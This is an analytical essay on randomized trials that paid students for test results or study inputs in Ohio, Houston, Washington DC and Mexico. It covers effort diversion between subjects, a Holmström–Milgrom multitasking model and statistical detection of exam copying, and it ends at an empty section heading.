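*The Power and Pitfalls of Education Incentives* (Allan and Fryer, 2011) concludes that schools should pay for inputs, but its summary of the evidence includes three programs elsewhere that rewarded results and raised scores. The first is the Kenyan scholarship program. The second, in Coshocton, a poor town in Ohio, paid children in grades three to six for test scores and raised their mathematics scores by 0.133σ. The third, in Israel, let high school seniors earn about $1,500 for passing their matriculation exams and had an estimated effect of 0.067σ.

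The Ohio program had no significant effect in reading, writing, science or social studies, and the Israeli estimate is only marginally significant. The gains in Ohio and Israel also appeared on the exams that earned the money, so they don't establish that students learned more. But New York's students didn't raise even the scores they were paid for, and the Ohio children were about the same age as New York's fourth graders. So young children can respond to payment for results, at least in mathematics, which is evidence against a general rule that such payments fail. A later trial in India compared the two kinds of payment directly.

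## Houston: paying for mathematics exercises lowered reading scores

Fryer suspected that the Dallas payments had drawn some bilingual children away from reading in Spanish, but he had no count of what unpaid children read. A later trial in Houston gave better evidence that payments can divert effort, because the program paid for only one of the several subjects the district tested. In 2010–11, fifth graders at 25 elementary schools could earn $2 for each mathematics objective they mastered, and their parents could earn another $2. Each objective was a single skill with its own short test. The children mastered more than twice as many objectives as those in 25 comparison schools. On the state tests, they scored slightly higher than the comparison children in mathematics and lower in reading.

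According to Fryer and Holden's *Multitasking, Dynamic Complementarities, and Incentives* (2013), the team invited the 71 elementary schools with the district's lowest mathematics scores, and 60 signed up. The team dropped the ten largest to save money, ranked the other 50 by earlier test scores and paired each school with its neighbor in the ranking. It then randomly chose one school in each pair to offer the payments.

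All fifty schools received the same software, Accelerated Math, whereas in Dallas only the paid schools received the reading software. One control school never used Accelerated Math and six others stopped during the year, but this probably had little effect on test scores, since two randomized trials of the software without payments found no significant benefit.

Parents could collect their $2 per objective only if they attended at least one conference with their child's teacher. They also earned $20 for each of up to eight conferences, and teachers earned $6 for each one they held. Teachers could also earn bonuses of up to $10,100 if their students did well on standardized tests. Teachers in the control schools were eligible for the same bonuses, according to a footnote in Fryer (2012), *Aligning Student, Parent, and Teacher Incentives*, the first paper on the trial, so the bonuses can't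 explain a gap between the groups. Students earned $226.67 on average over the year and parents $236.68. Because the program paid students, parents and teachers at the same time, the trial can't separate their responses.

### How a student earned two dollars

Earning the money took four steps:

1. The student took a diagnostic test, and the software produced practice sheets on the student's weak areas.
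2. The teacher assigned a sheet of six questions, which the student could take home and do with or without a parent.
3. The student scanned the finished sheet, and the software gave credit for five or more correct answers.
4. The teacher then gave a five-question test at school. Four correct answers counted as mastery and earned the $2.

A parent could not earn the money just by doing the practice sheet, because the child still had to pass the test at school. This was a stronger check than the quiz in Dallas, which a child could pass after hearing the plot from a friend. But a student who passed kept the $2 even if they had forgotten the skill by spring.

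Students could also earn money on easy material. The objectives ranged from second-grade to seventh-grade level, and every objective paid the same. In February, four months into the program, the organizers stopped teachers from assigning objectives below fourth-grade level. Fryer and Holden don't say why, or how many easy objectives students had mastered by then. Third-grade work may have been the right starting point for a fifth grader who was far behind, but for others it was a quick way to earn $2.

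### More exercises, lower scores in other subjects

Fryer and his co-authors revised the Houston paper several times. The last version, Fryer, Devi and Holden (2016), *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education*, reports a smaller loss in reading but also reports losses in two other subjects. The table gives the effects of offering the payments, with standard errors in parentheses. The Stanford 10 is a low-stakes national test that the district gave in May.

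| Outcome | 2013 version | 2016 version |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives mastered, paid | 1.087σ (0.031) | 1.083σ (0.032) |
| State mathematics test | 0.081σ (0.025) | 0.076σ (0.025) |
| State reading test | −0.077σ (0.027) | −0.039σ (0.027) |
| Stanford mathematics | 0.032σ (0.023) | 0.026σ (0.022) |
| Stanford reading | −0.104σ (0.023) | −0.044σ (0.023) |
| Stanford science | not given | −0.085σ (0.028) |
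| Stanford social studies | not given | −0.055σ (0.025) |

The gain on the state mathematics test was about a thirteenth of the gain in objectives, partly because the exercises covered only some of the test. Of the 152 fifth-grade objectives in the software, 105 matched a state standard, and 91 of those were in three of the test's six sections. In the 2013 version, scores rose by 0.137σ on those three sections and by a statistically insignificant 0.026σ on the rest. The students seem to have learned some of what they practiced and little beyond it. Kraft also finds such narrow learning in programs that pay nobody, and it can occur without gaming.

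Neither version explains why the reading estimate shrank. The 2016 estimate is −0.061σ after adjusting mainly for earlier test scores and −0.039σ after also adjusting for characteristics such as race and family income. Only the first is significant. The 2016 loss averaged over reading, science and social studies is 0.059σ, with a standard error of 0.019σ.

These standard errors are probably too small, because they ignore the similarity between pupils in the same school. When Fryer and Holden account for it in an appendix, the standard error of the state mathematics gain doubles to 0.051σ and the gain is no longer significant. The loss on the state reading test becomes only marginally significant, while the loss on the Stanford reading test remains clearly significant. The evidence for an average loss in reading is therefore moderate, and the evidence for an average gain in mathematics is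 weaker.

Intrinsic motivation did not change significantly. Students in the paid schools were 11 percentage points more likely to say they preferred mathematics to reading, which may help explain how they divided their effort.

### Strong students gained and weak students lost

The averages combine very different results. Fryer and Holden divided students into fifths by their pre-trial mathematics scores and compared each fifth with similar students in the control schools.

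| Outcome, 2013 version | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives mastered | 0.686σ (0.047) | 1.660σ (0.117) |
| State mathematics test | −0.004σ (0.049) | 0.228σ (0.082) |
| State reading test | −0.165σ (0.063) | 0.023σ (0.083) |

The strongest students gained a lot in mathematics with no visible loss in reading. The weakest also did many more exercises, but they gained nothing in mathematics and fell behind in reading. These results hold when the standard errors allow for similarity within schools, but they are imprecise. The interval for the strongest students' reading runs from −0.14σ to 0.19σ, which doesn't rule out a moderate loss. The difference in reading between the two groups is only marginally significant.

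The paid exercises did not raise the weak students' mathematics scores, contrary to the assumption behind input incentives. Fryer and Holden suggest that some students may have diverted effort within mathematics, doing the paid exercises instead of something more useful, such as paying attention in class.

The effects also lasted after the payments stopped in June 2011. *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education* (Fryer, Devi and Holden, 2012) reports the one-year results. The National Bureau of Economic Research distributes this earlier text under the later paper's title.

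| Time since the last payment | Weakest, mathematics | Weakest, reading | Strongest, mathematics | Strongest, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year, 2012 version | −0.223σ (0.056) | −0.170σ (0.080) | 0.135σ (0.080) | 0.103σ (0.086) |
| Two years, 2013 version | 0.021σ (0.069) | −0.219σ (0.084) | 0.271σ (0.110) | 0.016σ (0.084) |
| Two years, 2016 version | −0.042σ (0.064) | −0.133σ (0.069) | 0.331σ (0.127) | 0.053σ (0.089) |

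In Dallas, half of the reading gain disappeared within a year. In Houston, the weak students' reading loss was about as large two years later as at the end of the program, though in the 2016 version it is only marginally significant. Their mathematics scores fell sharply in the first year after the payments ended but recovered by the second. By then, about a third of the original students had no score on record, and the 2013 version's estimates for the strongest fifth come from only about 300 students.

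### A model of effort diversion

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this problem in 1991, and theorists of AI have since studied a similar one, in which a reward omits some of the designer's goals. Fryer and Holden apply the Holmström–Milgrom model to a student who divides effort between mathematics, *e*₁, and reading, *e*₂. It uses four other quantities:

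- α₁ and α₂ are the student's ability in each subject, meaning how much measured output a unit of effort produces.
- *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the rewards per unit of output.
- *c*₁ and *c*₂ determine how quickly effort in each subject becomes tiring.
- δ measures how far the subjects compete. If δ is positive, an hour of mathematics makes the next hour of reading harder.

The student earns *b*₁α₁*e*₁ + *b*₂α₂*e*₂ on average, and the effort costs ½(*c*₁*e*₁² + *c*₂*e*₂²) + δ*e*₁*e*₂. The last term is the extra cost of doing both. A student who wants the largest difference between reward and cost keeps working in each subject until one more unit of effort costs as much as it earns:

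α₁*b*₁ = *c*₁*e*₁ + δ*e*₂

α₂*b*₂ = *c*₂*e*₂ + δ*e*₁

To solve for *e*₁, multiply the first equation by *c*₂ and the second by δ, then subtract. The terms in *e*₂ cancel, which leaves

*e*₁ = (α₁*b*₁*c*₂ − δα₂*b*₂) / (*c*₁*c*₂ − δ²)

and, by the same steps,

*e*₂ = (α₂*b*₂*c*₁ − δα₁*b*₁) / (*c*₁*c*₂ − δ²)

The solution requires *c*₁*c*₂ to be larger than δ², so both denominators are positive. A higher reward for mathematics, *b*₁, therefore raises effort in mathematics. It also lowers effort in reading whenever δ is positive, because *b*₁ is multiplied by −δ in the formula for reading.

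Suppose that α and *c* are 1 in both subjects, δ is 0.5, and both rewards start at 1. Houston paid nothing for reading, so *b*₂ can stand for children's other reasons to read, such as grades, praise or pleasure. At these values, the student puts 0.67 units of effort into each subject. If a payment raises *b*₁ to 1.4, effort in mathematics rises to 1.2 and effort in reading falls to 0.4. The student reads less even though total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.6.

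The result depends on δ:

| δ | Mathematics, before and after | Reading, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (subjects compete) | 0.67 → 1.20 | 0.67 → 0.40 |
| 0 (subjects independent) | 1.00 → 1.40 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| −0.5 (subjects help each other) | 2.00 → 2.53 | 2.00 → 2.27 |

If δ were negative, paying for mathematics would also improve reading. This could happen if a child who settles down to one kind of homework finds it easier to start the next. Fryer and Holden's model predicts diversion because they assume that δ is positive, and only data can show whether that assumption is right for a given group of students.

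The formulas also suggest that raising the reward for reading would fix the problem. In the first example, raising it from 1 to 1.2 would return reading effort to 0.67 and still leave mathematics effort at 1.07, well above where it started. That increase is half as large as the increase in the mathematics reward.

### Why weak students lost more

The simple model does not explain the gap between strong and weak students. Fryer and Holden's formula implies that more able students divert more effort from reading, although they state that the model predicts less diversion among these students, provided that students are fairly sure of their ability. Raising *b*₁ by one unit lowers reading effort by δα₁/(*c*₁*c*₂ − δ²), which increases with α₁. In the example, a student with an ability of 1.5 in both subjects would cut reading effort by 0.40 instead of 0.27.

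The model can match the Houston results if mathematics and reading compete less for strong students' effort. With a δ of 0.1, the same payment would lower their reading effort by only 0.04. Fryer suggested something similar in 2012, when he wrote that high achievers may find effort less costly or their tasks less in competition. In the formula, only weaker competition would help, because a lower effort cost *c* makes the drop in reading larger. Weaker competition is plausible, since a child who finishes the exercises quickly has time left to read, but nobody measured δ separately for the two groups before the results were known.

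In 2016, Fryer and colleagues reported evidence against another explanation for the reading losses, that teachers moved class time from reading to mathematics. If teachers had done this, the losses should have been worst where one teacher taught both subjects. Instead, scores in the unpaid subjects rose by 0.216σ where one teacher taught both and fell by 0.177σ where students had separate teachers for mathematics and reading.

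This makes it unlikely that teachers' use of class time explains the losses, but it also complicates the explanation based on students. Students in the classes with separate teachers did worse in the unpaid subjects without doing better in mathematics, the paid one. Students in the other classes did better in both, which is the pattern for a negative δ. The team did not randomize how schools organized their classes, and dividing fifty schools this way makes each estimate less reliable.

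### Do students learn that they are weak?

The version with the one-year results adds to the model the idea that students don't know their own ability and learn about it by trying. A child who hardly practices learns little from a poor score, because lack of practice could explain it. Fryer and colleagues argue that a child who is paid to do a hundred exercises and still scores poorly, and so can't blame lack of practice, may conclude that effort is not worth it and do less the following year.

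In the model, a student's new belief about their ability is a weighted average of their old belief and their latest result. The weight on the result is the student's uncertainty about their ability divided by the sum of that uncertainty and the noise in the result, both measured as variances. If the two are equal, the old belief and the result each get half the weight. After the first year, students below a certain level of ability reduce their effort, and students above it increase theirs. If students who are good at one subject tend to be good at others, a child who does badly in mathematics may also lose confidence in reading.

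The one-year results fit this prediction, since the weakest students did worse in both subjects. Fryer and colleagues also checked whether students who gained less from their practice than they might have expected did worse later. Within the paid schools, they predicted each student's state mathematics score from the number of objectives mastered. A year later, the fifth of students who had fallen furthest short of their predicted score scored 0.252σ below the middle fifth, and the fifth who had beaten it by the most scored 0.498σ above the middle fifth.

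This check is weak evidence because the students who fell short were not chosen at random. A student who masters many objectives and still scores poorly may be worse at mathematics than earlier tests had shown, and would then score poorly the next year even if not discouraged. The same comparison in the control schools might have helped, but the paper reports it only for paid students.

The two-year results are harder to explain by discouragement. If the weak students had concluded that they were bad at mathematics, their mathematics scores should have stayed down, but they recovered and reading scores did not. By 2013, Fryer and Holden thought a different mechanism was more important. Skills build on earlier skills, so a child who reads less in fifth grade gets less out of reading in sixth. In their model, ability in the second year equals ability in the first plus a fraction of the first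 year's effort. This could explain why the strong students' mathematics gain and the weak students' reading loss both lasted. They also point out that discouragement from mathematics should have hurt mathematics most, but reading fell during the program year. Children who have already taken state tests in third and fourth grade may have little left to learn about their ability.

The authors developed these explanations after seeing the results, and by 2016 they had replaced the model with another one. They say in that version that their original analysis plan did not include a test for diversion. The scores show that weak students fell behind in reading but don't show why.

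### Raising the price to $4 and $6

The team twice raised the payment to students without warning, to $4 per objective for four weeks from mid-February and to $6 for one week in early May.

| Payment per objective | Objectives per week, 2013 version | Objectives per week, 2016 version |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2.05 | 2.32 |
| $4 | 3.52 | 2.81 |
| $6 | 5.80 | 5.79 |

Both versions show that students worked much faster at $6. They differ on the increase at $4, which is 72 percent in one and 21 percent in the other, and the 2016 paper doesn't explain the change. Fryer and Holden summarize the 2013 figures as a price elasticity of 0.87, which means that raising the payment by 1 percent increased the number of objectives by about 0.87 percent. The 2016 paper gives an elasticity of 0.73.

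A permanent raise might have had a smaller effect. Students knew the higher payments were temporary, so they had a reason to work hard for a week and rest afterward. The extra money was also partly meant to help students prepare for the year's main tests. Both periods came shortly before those tests, when teachers may have assigned more practice anyway.

Fryer and Holden tested their model by fitting it to the weeks when the payment was $2, then predicting how many objectives each student would master at $4 and $6. The predictions accounted for 47 percent of the variation between students at $4 and 39 percent at $6. That is reasonable for a simple model, but the test covered only the paid exercises, so the model could still be wrong about reading.

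The price increases in Houston help explain the results in New York, where students could not say how to earn more on the next test. In Houston every student knew how to earn more, and students did more exercises when the price went up. This supports Fryer's view that children respond to money when they know what to do for it. But the weakest students in Houston did not learn much from the exercises, even though they knew how to earn the reward.

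### Washington, DC: paying for five behaviors

If paying for one subject diverts effort from others, a school might avoid the problem by paying for several things. The Washington program paid for attendance, good behavior and three measures that each school chose. In 2008–09 and 2009–10, students at 17 of the 34 schools could earn up to $100 every two weeks. In the second year, one of the three chosen measures had to be results on short tests given during the year, so the program paid for outputs as well as inputs. Students earned an average of $532.85 in the first year and $697.95 in the second.

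Fryer's 2010 estimate covered only the first year. Fryer and colleagues later added the second year and estimated these effects on the city's tests, which earned students nothing:

| Year | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 0.154σ (0.025) | 0.179σ (0.025) |
| 2009–10 | 0.109σ (0.034) | 0.080σ (0.033) |
| Both, per year | 0.139σ (0.020) | 0.146σ (0.020) |

Scores rose in both subjects, and the weakest students gained most, whereas in Houston the strongest students had done best. Students in the lowest fifth in mathematics gained 0.208 standard deviations on the average of the two tests, compared with 0.079 in the highest fifth.

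The results are less certain than the small standard errors imply. Allowing for similarities among students in the same school makes the standard errors three or four times as large. The first-year effects on most outcomes remain statistically significant, but the second-year and combined effects are just short of significance. With a standard error of 0.08σ, the 95% confidence interval for mathematics would run from about −0.02σ to 0.30σ. As in 2010, the estimates also rely on statistical adjustments for differences between the groups at the start.

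The paid behaviors changed unevenly. Students were 8.7 percentage points more likely to say they completed their homework. The share with a recorded behavioral offense fell by 8.6 points in the first year but rose by 5.1 points in the second, although students were paid for good behavior in both years. Fryer and colleagues report the two-year average, a fall of 3.2 points. Attendance hardly changed, possibly because the program paid students to arrive on time, while official attendance was counted at 10 a.m.

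The model predicts this contrast with Houston, since most of the behaviors paid for in Washington could help in either subject. But the programs also differed in age group, length and amount paid, and Houston paid parents too. The 2016 paper acknowledges that differences between the cities may explain some of the contrast. The Washington results cover only mathematics and reading, so they don't show whether students neglected science or social studies.

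### Coshocton: paying for five subjects

The Ohio trial, by the economist Eric Bettinger, paid for test scores in five subjects but raised them only in mathematics. According to J-PAL's *The Effect of Financial Incentives on Elementary School Test Scores*, 2,842 children in four schools took part. Each year, a lottery picked eight of the sixteen school-grade combinations to receive the offer. Children earned $15 for each "proficient" score and $20 for each higher one, up to $100 a year. The school district paid them in gift certificates funded by a foundation, which local stores accepted only for children's items so that parents couldn't take the money.

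J-PAL puts the mathematics gain at about 0.15σ, close to Fryer's 0.13σ. Paying for every subject may have protected the other subjects from losses like those in Houston, but it didn't improve them. J-PAL's explanation is that children can raise a mathematics score by memorizing, while reading improves more slowly. In the model, this would mean a low α₂. The reward for reading enters as α₂*b*₂, so paying for reading would bring little extra effort.

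The children did read about one more book a year, so the offer may have changed their reading without changing their scores. According to J-PAL, teachers' responses to later surveys suggest that changes in their teaching account for part of the mathematics gain. Children who were already proficient in mathematics benefited most. Some of the weakest improved too, but the program did not increase the number who reached the proficient level, where the payments began.

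## Mexico: exam payments raised both learning and copying

Fryer's team took precautions against cheating in Dallas and New York, and researchers in Mexico also measured how much students cheated. Between 2008 and 2011, the Aligning Learning Incentives (ALI) program offered money for mathematics exam scores in 88 federal high schools with more than 40,000 students. Where students could earn the money, their scores rose, but they also copied from one another much more than students elsewhere, and the copying increased over time.

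Behrman, Parker and colleagues (2012), in *Aligning Learning Incentives of Students and Teachers*, describe how they randomly divided the schools into four groups:

- Student pay (20 schools): students earned money for their own exam results.
- Teacher pay (20 schools): mathematics teachers earned money for their students' results.
- Combined pay (20 schools): students and mathematics teachers both earned money, with bonuses for the results of classmates and colleagues. Other teachers and principals also received a share.
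- No pay (28 schools): these were the control schools.

Most of the schools were rural because the researchers wanted each one to be at least ten miles from the next federal high school, so that students wouldn't pick a school for the money. About 40 percent of the students already received cash from Oportunidades, a government program that pays poor families when their children attend school.

### What a better result paid

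Students in grades 10 to 12 took a mathematics exam on that grade's curriculum at the end of each year. The program sorted the results into four levels and compared each student's level with an earlier one. For tenth graders, the starting level came from ENLACE, a national test that they had taken in ninth grade. The tenth-grade payments, in pesos, were:

| Level at the start | Finished at Basic | Finished at Proficient | Finished at Advanced |
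|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Basic | 4,000 | 9,000 | 15,000 |
| Basic | 2,500 | 7,500 | 13,500 |
| Proficient | 0 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Advanced | 0 | 4,500 | 10,500 |

Anyone who finished at Pre-Basic earned nothing. The eleventh-grade payments were the same, except that students who stayed at Basic earned nothing. Twelfth graders earned 5,000 pesos for Proficient and 10,000 for Advanced, regardless of their starting level.

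Behrman and colleagues use an exchange rate of about 11 pesos to the dollar in one place and about 12 when converting the program's costs. At those rates, moving from Pre-Basic to Basic paid $330 to $365. The average tenth grader in the student-pay schools earned 2,515 pesos in the second year, or $210 to $230, close to what New York's seventh graders earned. But the Mexican program paid far more for improvement than New York's did.

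The payment schedule let some students earn more by deliberately scoring low in tenth grade. A student who expected to reach Basic in both tenth and eleventh grade would earn 2,500 pesos in total for doing so, but 4,000 for finishing tenth grade at Pre-Basic and then reaching Basic. The designers noticed this loophole but kept it because they wanted to stress that the goal was Proficient, and they thought students would be too unsure of their scores to plan that far ahead.

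A student could also be rated Proficient without having mastered the course. The exams followed the official curriculum, which was far too hard for most of these students. Under the usual method of setting cut-offs, 77 percent of tenth graders and more than 92 percent of older students would have been at Pre-Basic in the first year, and hardly anyone would have earned the larger payments. The researchers instead chose cut-offs that gave the control schools roughly the same mix of levels as on ENLACE.

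Teachers earned 5 percent of what each student's result was worth and lost 125 pesos for most students whose results got worse. In the combined scheme, tenth and eleventh graders also received 1 percent of their classmates' earnings to encourage them to help one another.

### Detecting copied answers

State officials, not teachers, ran the exams. They put one monitor in each class, brought the papers on exam day and had to account for every copy afterward. This made it hard for teachers to coach students on the questions or change students' answers, but students could still copy from a neighbor.

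Two teams looked for copying by comparing students' multiple-choice answers. The statistician George Wesolowsky did this for Behrman and colleagues, using a method with four steps:

1. Estimate how difficult each question was and how able each student was, which gives each student's chance of answering each question correctly.
2. For every pair of students in a grade, work out how many answers would match if they had worked alone, assuming that all the wrong answers to a question are equally tempting.
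3. Flag the pairs with far more matches than chance would produce.
4. Label the student with the lower ninth-grade score as the copier and the other as the source.

Shared wrong answers are the strongest evidence of copying. Suppose each question has three wrong choices and two students miss the same ten questions. If they guessed independently, the chance that they chose the same wrong answer all ten times is one in 3¹⁰, or about one in 59,000. Ten shared correct answers would mean little, because two good students would often both answer correctly.

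However, some wrong answers are usually more tempting than others, so many students make the same mistake without copying. *Cheating and Incentives* (Martinelli, Parker and colleagues, 2018) therefore compared pairs of students in the same classroom with pairs in different classrooms. Students in different classrooms can hardly copy from each other, so any similarity between their answers is probably coincidence. The researchers could then count the pairs within a classroom whose answers were more alike than coincidence would explain.

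Classmates also share a teacher and may have learned the same mistake. That could inflate the number of suspicious matches everywhere, but it doesn't explain why they were so much more common where students were paid.

Behrman and colleagues checked their labels of copiers and sources by comparing students' exam scores with their ninth-grade scores. In the combined-pay schools in the second year, copiers' scores had risen by 191 points, where 100 points is one standard deviation. Their sources' scores had risen by 21 points and uninvolved students' scores by 9. Part of this gap is automatic, because the student who started lower is by definition labeled the copier, but a rise of nearly two standard deviations is hard to explain without copying.

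### How many students copied

According to *Learning to cheat* (2018), the American Economic Association's summary of the study by Martinelli and colleagues, 5 to 7.5 percent of students cheated when nobody paid them. In the student-pay schools, the share was 11 percent in the first year, about 27 percent in the second and 30 percent in the third. The shares in the combined-pay schools were almost identical. In the teacher-pay schools, cheating stayed close to the level in the control schools.

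Behrman and colleagues report copiers separately by grade. Each cell gives the percentages for tenth, eleventh and twelfth grade.

| Schools | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay | 3.7 / 4.5 / 5.7 | 3.5 / 3.5 / 2.4 | 3.1 / 4.6 / 2.5 |
| Teacher pay | 3.4 / 3.9 / 3.7 | 4.3 / 6.2 / 3.4 | 4.1 / 4.1 / 4.0 |
| Student pay | 5.1 / 10.9 / 5.2 | 6.3 / 19.1 / 12.7 | 8.0 / 19.8 / 17.5 |
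| Combined pay | 3.7 / 10.1 / 2.7 | 6.5 / 17.2 / 10.6 | 10.2 / 23.8 / 15.4 |

Including the students who were copied from brings the third-year figures for student pay to 13, 28 and 25 percent. Behrman and colleagues regard their counts as an upper bound, because their threshold was loose enough to be sure of flagging at least one innocent pair. That is doubtful, because the 30 percent found by Martinelli and colleagues is higher than the count for any of the three grades, and both methods would probably have missed a student who copied only two or three answers.

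A few schools accounted for most of the copying. Among eleventh graders in the student-pay schools in the second year, three schools had 22 percent of the students but 73 percent of the copiers. Even within one school, more than 75 percent of the students in one classroom copied, while another classroom had no cheating.

There is no sign that teachers joined in. Copying was no more common where only teachers could earn money. The exams also reused 30 percent of their questions each year, and the paid schools did not do especially well on those questions, which suggests that teachers were not drilling students on old papers.

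The combined scheme paid students 1 percent of what their classmates earned, which gave them a small reason to let others copy. If copied answers earned a classmate 4,000 pesos, the student who supplied them received 40, or less than $4. Copying was about as common in the student-pay schools, where students received nothing for letting others copy, so this bonus probably made little difference.

### When copying is worth it

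A simple model describes a student's choice. Student *i* would score *s*ᵢ by working alone and could copy from student *j*, who would score *s*ⱼ. Each point is worth *b* to the student, and copying from *j* has a cost, *c*ᵢⱼ, which includes the difficulty of seeing the answers, the risk of getting caught and any guilt. Working alone is worth *bs*ᵢ, and copying is worth *bs*ⱼ − *c*ᵢⱼ. Dividing both by *b* shows that the student copies if

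*s*ⱼ − *c*ᵢⱼ/*b* ≥ *s*ᵢ

If several classmates meet this condition, the student copies from the one for whom the left side is largest.

Suppose a student would score 50 alone. A neighbor would score 60, and copying from the neighbor costs 20. The best student in the class would score 90 but sits across the room, so copying from that student costs 100.

| Value of a point, *b* | Work alone | Copy the neighbor | Copy the top student | Choice |
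|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | −10 | Work alone |
| 2.2 | 50 | 50.9 | 44.5 | Copy the neighbor |
| 3 | 50 | 53.3 | 56.7 | Copy the top student |

At low payments nobody copies. Copying from the neighbor becomes worthwhile once a point is worth 2, and copying from the top student becomes the better choice at about 2.67. A higher payment can therefore lead more students to copy and lead those already copying to choose better students, which adds more to their scores.

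Only the ratio of cost to payment matters, so if closer monitoring doubled both costs, the student would work alone even at a payment of 3. Learning also makes copying less tempting. If the student studied enough to score 58 alone, copying the neighbor would add only two points and would not be worth it until *b* reached 10. But copying the top student would still be worth it once *b* reached about 3.1.

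The Mexican program paid students for reaching cut-off scores, so a few extra correct answers could be worth thousands of pesos to a student just below a cut-off and nothing to a student far from one. The value of copying therefore varied a great deal, even among students sitting side by side.

### Why copying grew

One explanation is that students came to believe they would be paid. Schools heard about the program well into the first semester, and students heard even later. The American Economic Association suggests that some students didn't know about the payments in the first year or doubted they would come, and that cheating rose sharply after the first payout. In the model, a student who expects only a one-in-three chance of being paid acts as though *b* were a third of its real size.

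Students may also have become better at copying or less ashamed of it, either of which would lower *c*. Martinelli and colleagues write that students "may have learned to cheat", because the number of cheating students in each classroom rose over the years. Students who have already sat the exam know how closely the monitor watches and which classmates will help, and the stigma may fade as more students copy.

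Comparing grades gives a rough test of the explanations. New tenth graders in the third year had never taken the exam, but they could have learned from older students that the program really paid. In the student-pay schools, 8.0 percent of them copied, compared with 5.1 percent of tenth graders in the first year. Among twelfth graders, many of whom had already taken the exam twice by the third year, the share rose from 5.2 to 17.5 percent. Neither grade showed such a rise in the control schools. Experience with the exam therefore seems to matter, although age could be part of the reason, since eleventh graders copied about twice as much as tenth graders even in the first year, when the exam was new to everyone.

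Even after an adjustment for copying, the estimated gain among tenth graders in the student-pay schools rose from 0.17σ in the first year to 0.32σ in the third. This pattern fits with students coming to trust the offer of payment, which would have given them more reason both to study and to copy. Behrman and colleagues also point out that the exam was familiar by then. A one-year trial would have missed most of the copying and part of the gains.

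### How much of the money came from cheating

The American Economic Association reports that students gained "approximately 65 to 72 percent" of the payments through cheating, but it doesn't explain how it calculated the figure. If the figure means the share of the money that students would not have earned without cheating, it's hard to reconcile with the data on payments.

In the second year, the student-pay schools cost 2,080 pesos per student. Behrman and colleagues applied the same payment rules to the control schools and found that students there, few of whom copied, would have earned 1,163 pesos each, or 56 percent as much. If the paid students could have earned at least that much without cheating, cheating accounted for at most about 44 percent of the cost.

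The figure might instead be the share of the money that went to students who cheated, including some who would have earned a payment anyway. The 27 percent of students who cheated in the second year would then have received roughly 5,000 to 5,500 pesos each, which is possible because a student could earn 9,000 pesos by moving up two levels. But the other students would have averaged only about 800 to 1,000 pesos, less than the control students would have earned. That would be odd if the program had helped honest students learn more, unless the students who cheated were also the ones most likely to have earned money honestly. The figure could also refer only to the extra payments. The safest conclusion is that students who cheated received much more than their share of the money.

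The Association's summary also simplifies the payment rule by stating that students had to move up a level to earn anything. The program also paid many students who stayed at the same level and some who dropped from Advanced to Proficient.

### What students learned

To estimate learning, Behrman and colleagues replaced each copier's score with the score expected of honest control students with similar earlier results. This assumes that copiers learned nothing extra from the program. A harsher version gave every copier the score of a control student at the 25th percentile. The table tracks the students who entered tenth grade in 2008.

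| Effect on the ALI exam | 10th grade | 11th grade | 12th grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student pay, no adjustment | 0.19σ | 0.56σ | 0.42σ |
| Student pay, adjusted | 0.17σ | 0.30σ | 0.23σ |
| Student pay, harsher adjustment | 0.15σ | 0.16σ | 0.13σ |
| Combined pay, no adjustment | 0.32σ | 0.67σ | 0.90σ |
| Combined pay, adjusted | 0.31σ | 0.44σ | 0.57σ |
| Combined pay, harsher adjustment | 0.31σ | 0.33σ | 0.41σ |

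The main adjustment for copying removes nearly half of the apparent eleventh-grade gain from student pay. The harsher adjustment removes more than 70 percent of it and leaves the twelfth-grade gain statistically insignificant. It's unclear which is closer to the truth. The harsher adjustment makes sense if students who copied had not studied, and the main one makes sense if they were otherwise like their classmates. The gains from combined pay are large by Kraft's standards with either adjustment.

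Control students had no money riding on the exam and may not have tried as hard, which would also exaggerate the gains. Behrman and colleagues set two limits on this effect, using the milder adjustment for copying:

- The stricter limit treats the whole effect of student pay as higher test-day effort. If students in the combined-pay schools tried no harder on the day than those in the student-pay schools, the difference between the two groups is learning. In the third year it was 0.31σ in tenth grade, 0.17σ in eleventh and 0.34σ in twelfth.
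- The other limit assumes that test-day effort explains only the first-year effect of student pay and that control students tried just as hard in later years. Third-year gains of 0.15σ, 0.12σ and 0.13σ then remain for student pay, and 0.47σ, 0.29σ and 0.47σ for combined pay.

They find the second assumption more plausible because the control schools' raw scores hardly changed over the three years. Under that assumption and the harsher adjustment for copying, the estimated gains are only 0.13σ, 0.05σ and 0.02σ for student pay, but still 0.42σ, 0.16σ and 0.30σ for combined pay.

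Students' questionnaire answers suggest that some of the gain was real. In the third year, students in the student-pay schools reported studying mathematics for 12 to 24 minutes more a week than control students, who reported about four and a half hours. The paid students were also less likely to report texting or watching television while doing homework. They said they spent no less time on other subjects, so the payments don't seem to have diverted effort as they did in Houston, although Behrman and colleagues give no test results from other subjects. Students of every starting level made gains on the exam, while in Houston the weakest gained nothing in mathematics.

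### A national test that paid nothing

In the spring of twelfth grade, students also took ENLACE, for which the program paid nothing. In the third year, the effects on mathematics scores, with standard errors in parentheses, were:

| Schools | Effect on twelfth-grade ENLACE |
|---|---|
| Student pay | −0.19σ (0.09) |
| Teacher pay | −0.16σ (0.09) |
| Combined pay | 0.18σ (0.14) |

ENLACE is a broader test than the ALI exam, so Kraft's ratios imply that the adjusted gain of 0.23σ from student pay would shrink to about 0.06σ to 0.11σ on ENLACE. The interval for student pay on ENLACE runs from −0.37σ to −0.01σ, which excludes even this smaller gain. The estimate for combined pay is close to what the same ratios imply, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

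Behrman and colleagues call the loss under student pay anomalous and suggest that students may have saved their effort for the ALI exam at the end of the year. This can't fully explain the loss, because scores were almost as low in the teacher-pay schools, where students weren't paid. It seems more likely that the control schools happened to do unusually well on ENLACE that year.

The teacher-pay schools can serve as another comparison group, because paying teachers had almost no effect on ALI scores. Relative to those schools, student pay barely changed ENLACE scores, while combined pay raised them by about 0.34σ. This comparison is imprecise and wasn't planned in advance, but combined pay also did more than student pay on the ALI exam. On this evidence, combined pay probably produced a good deal of learning, but the case that student pay alone did so is much weaker.

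### Why paying both worked better

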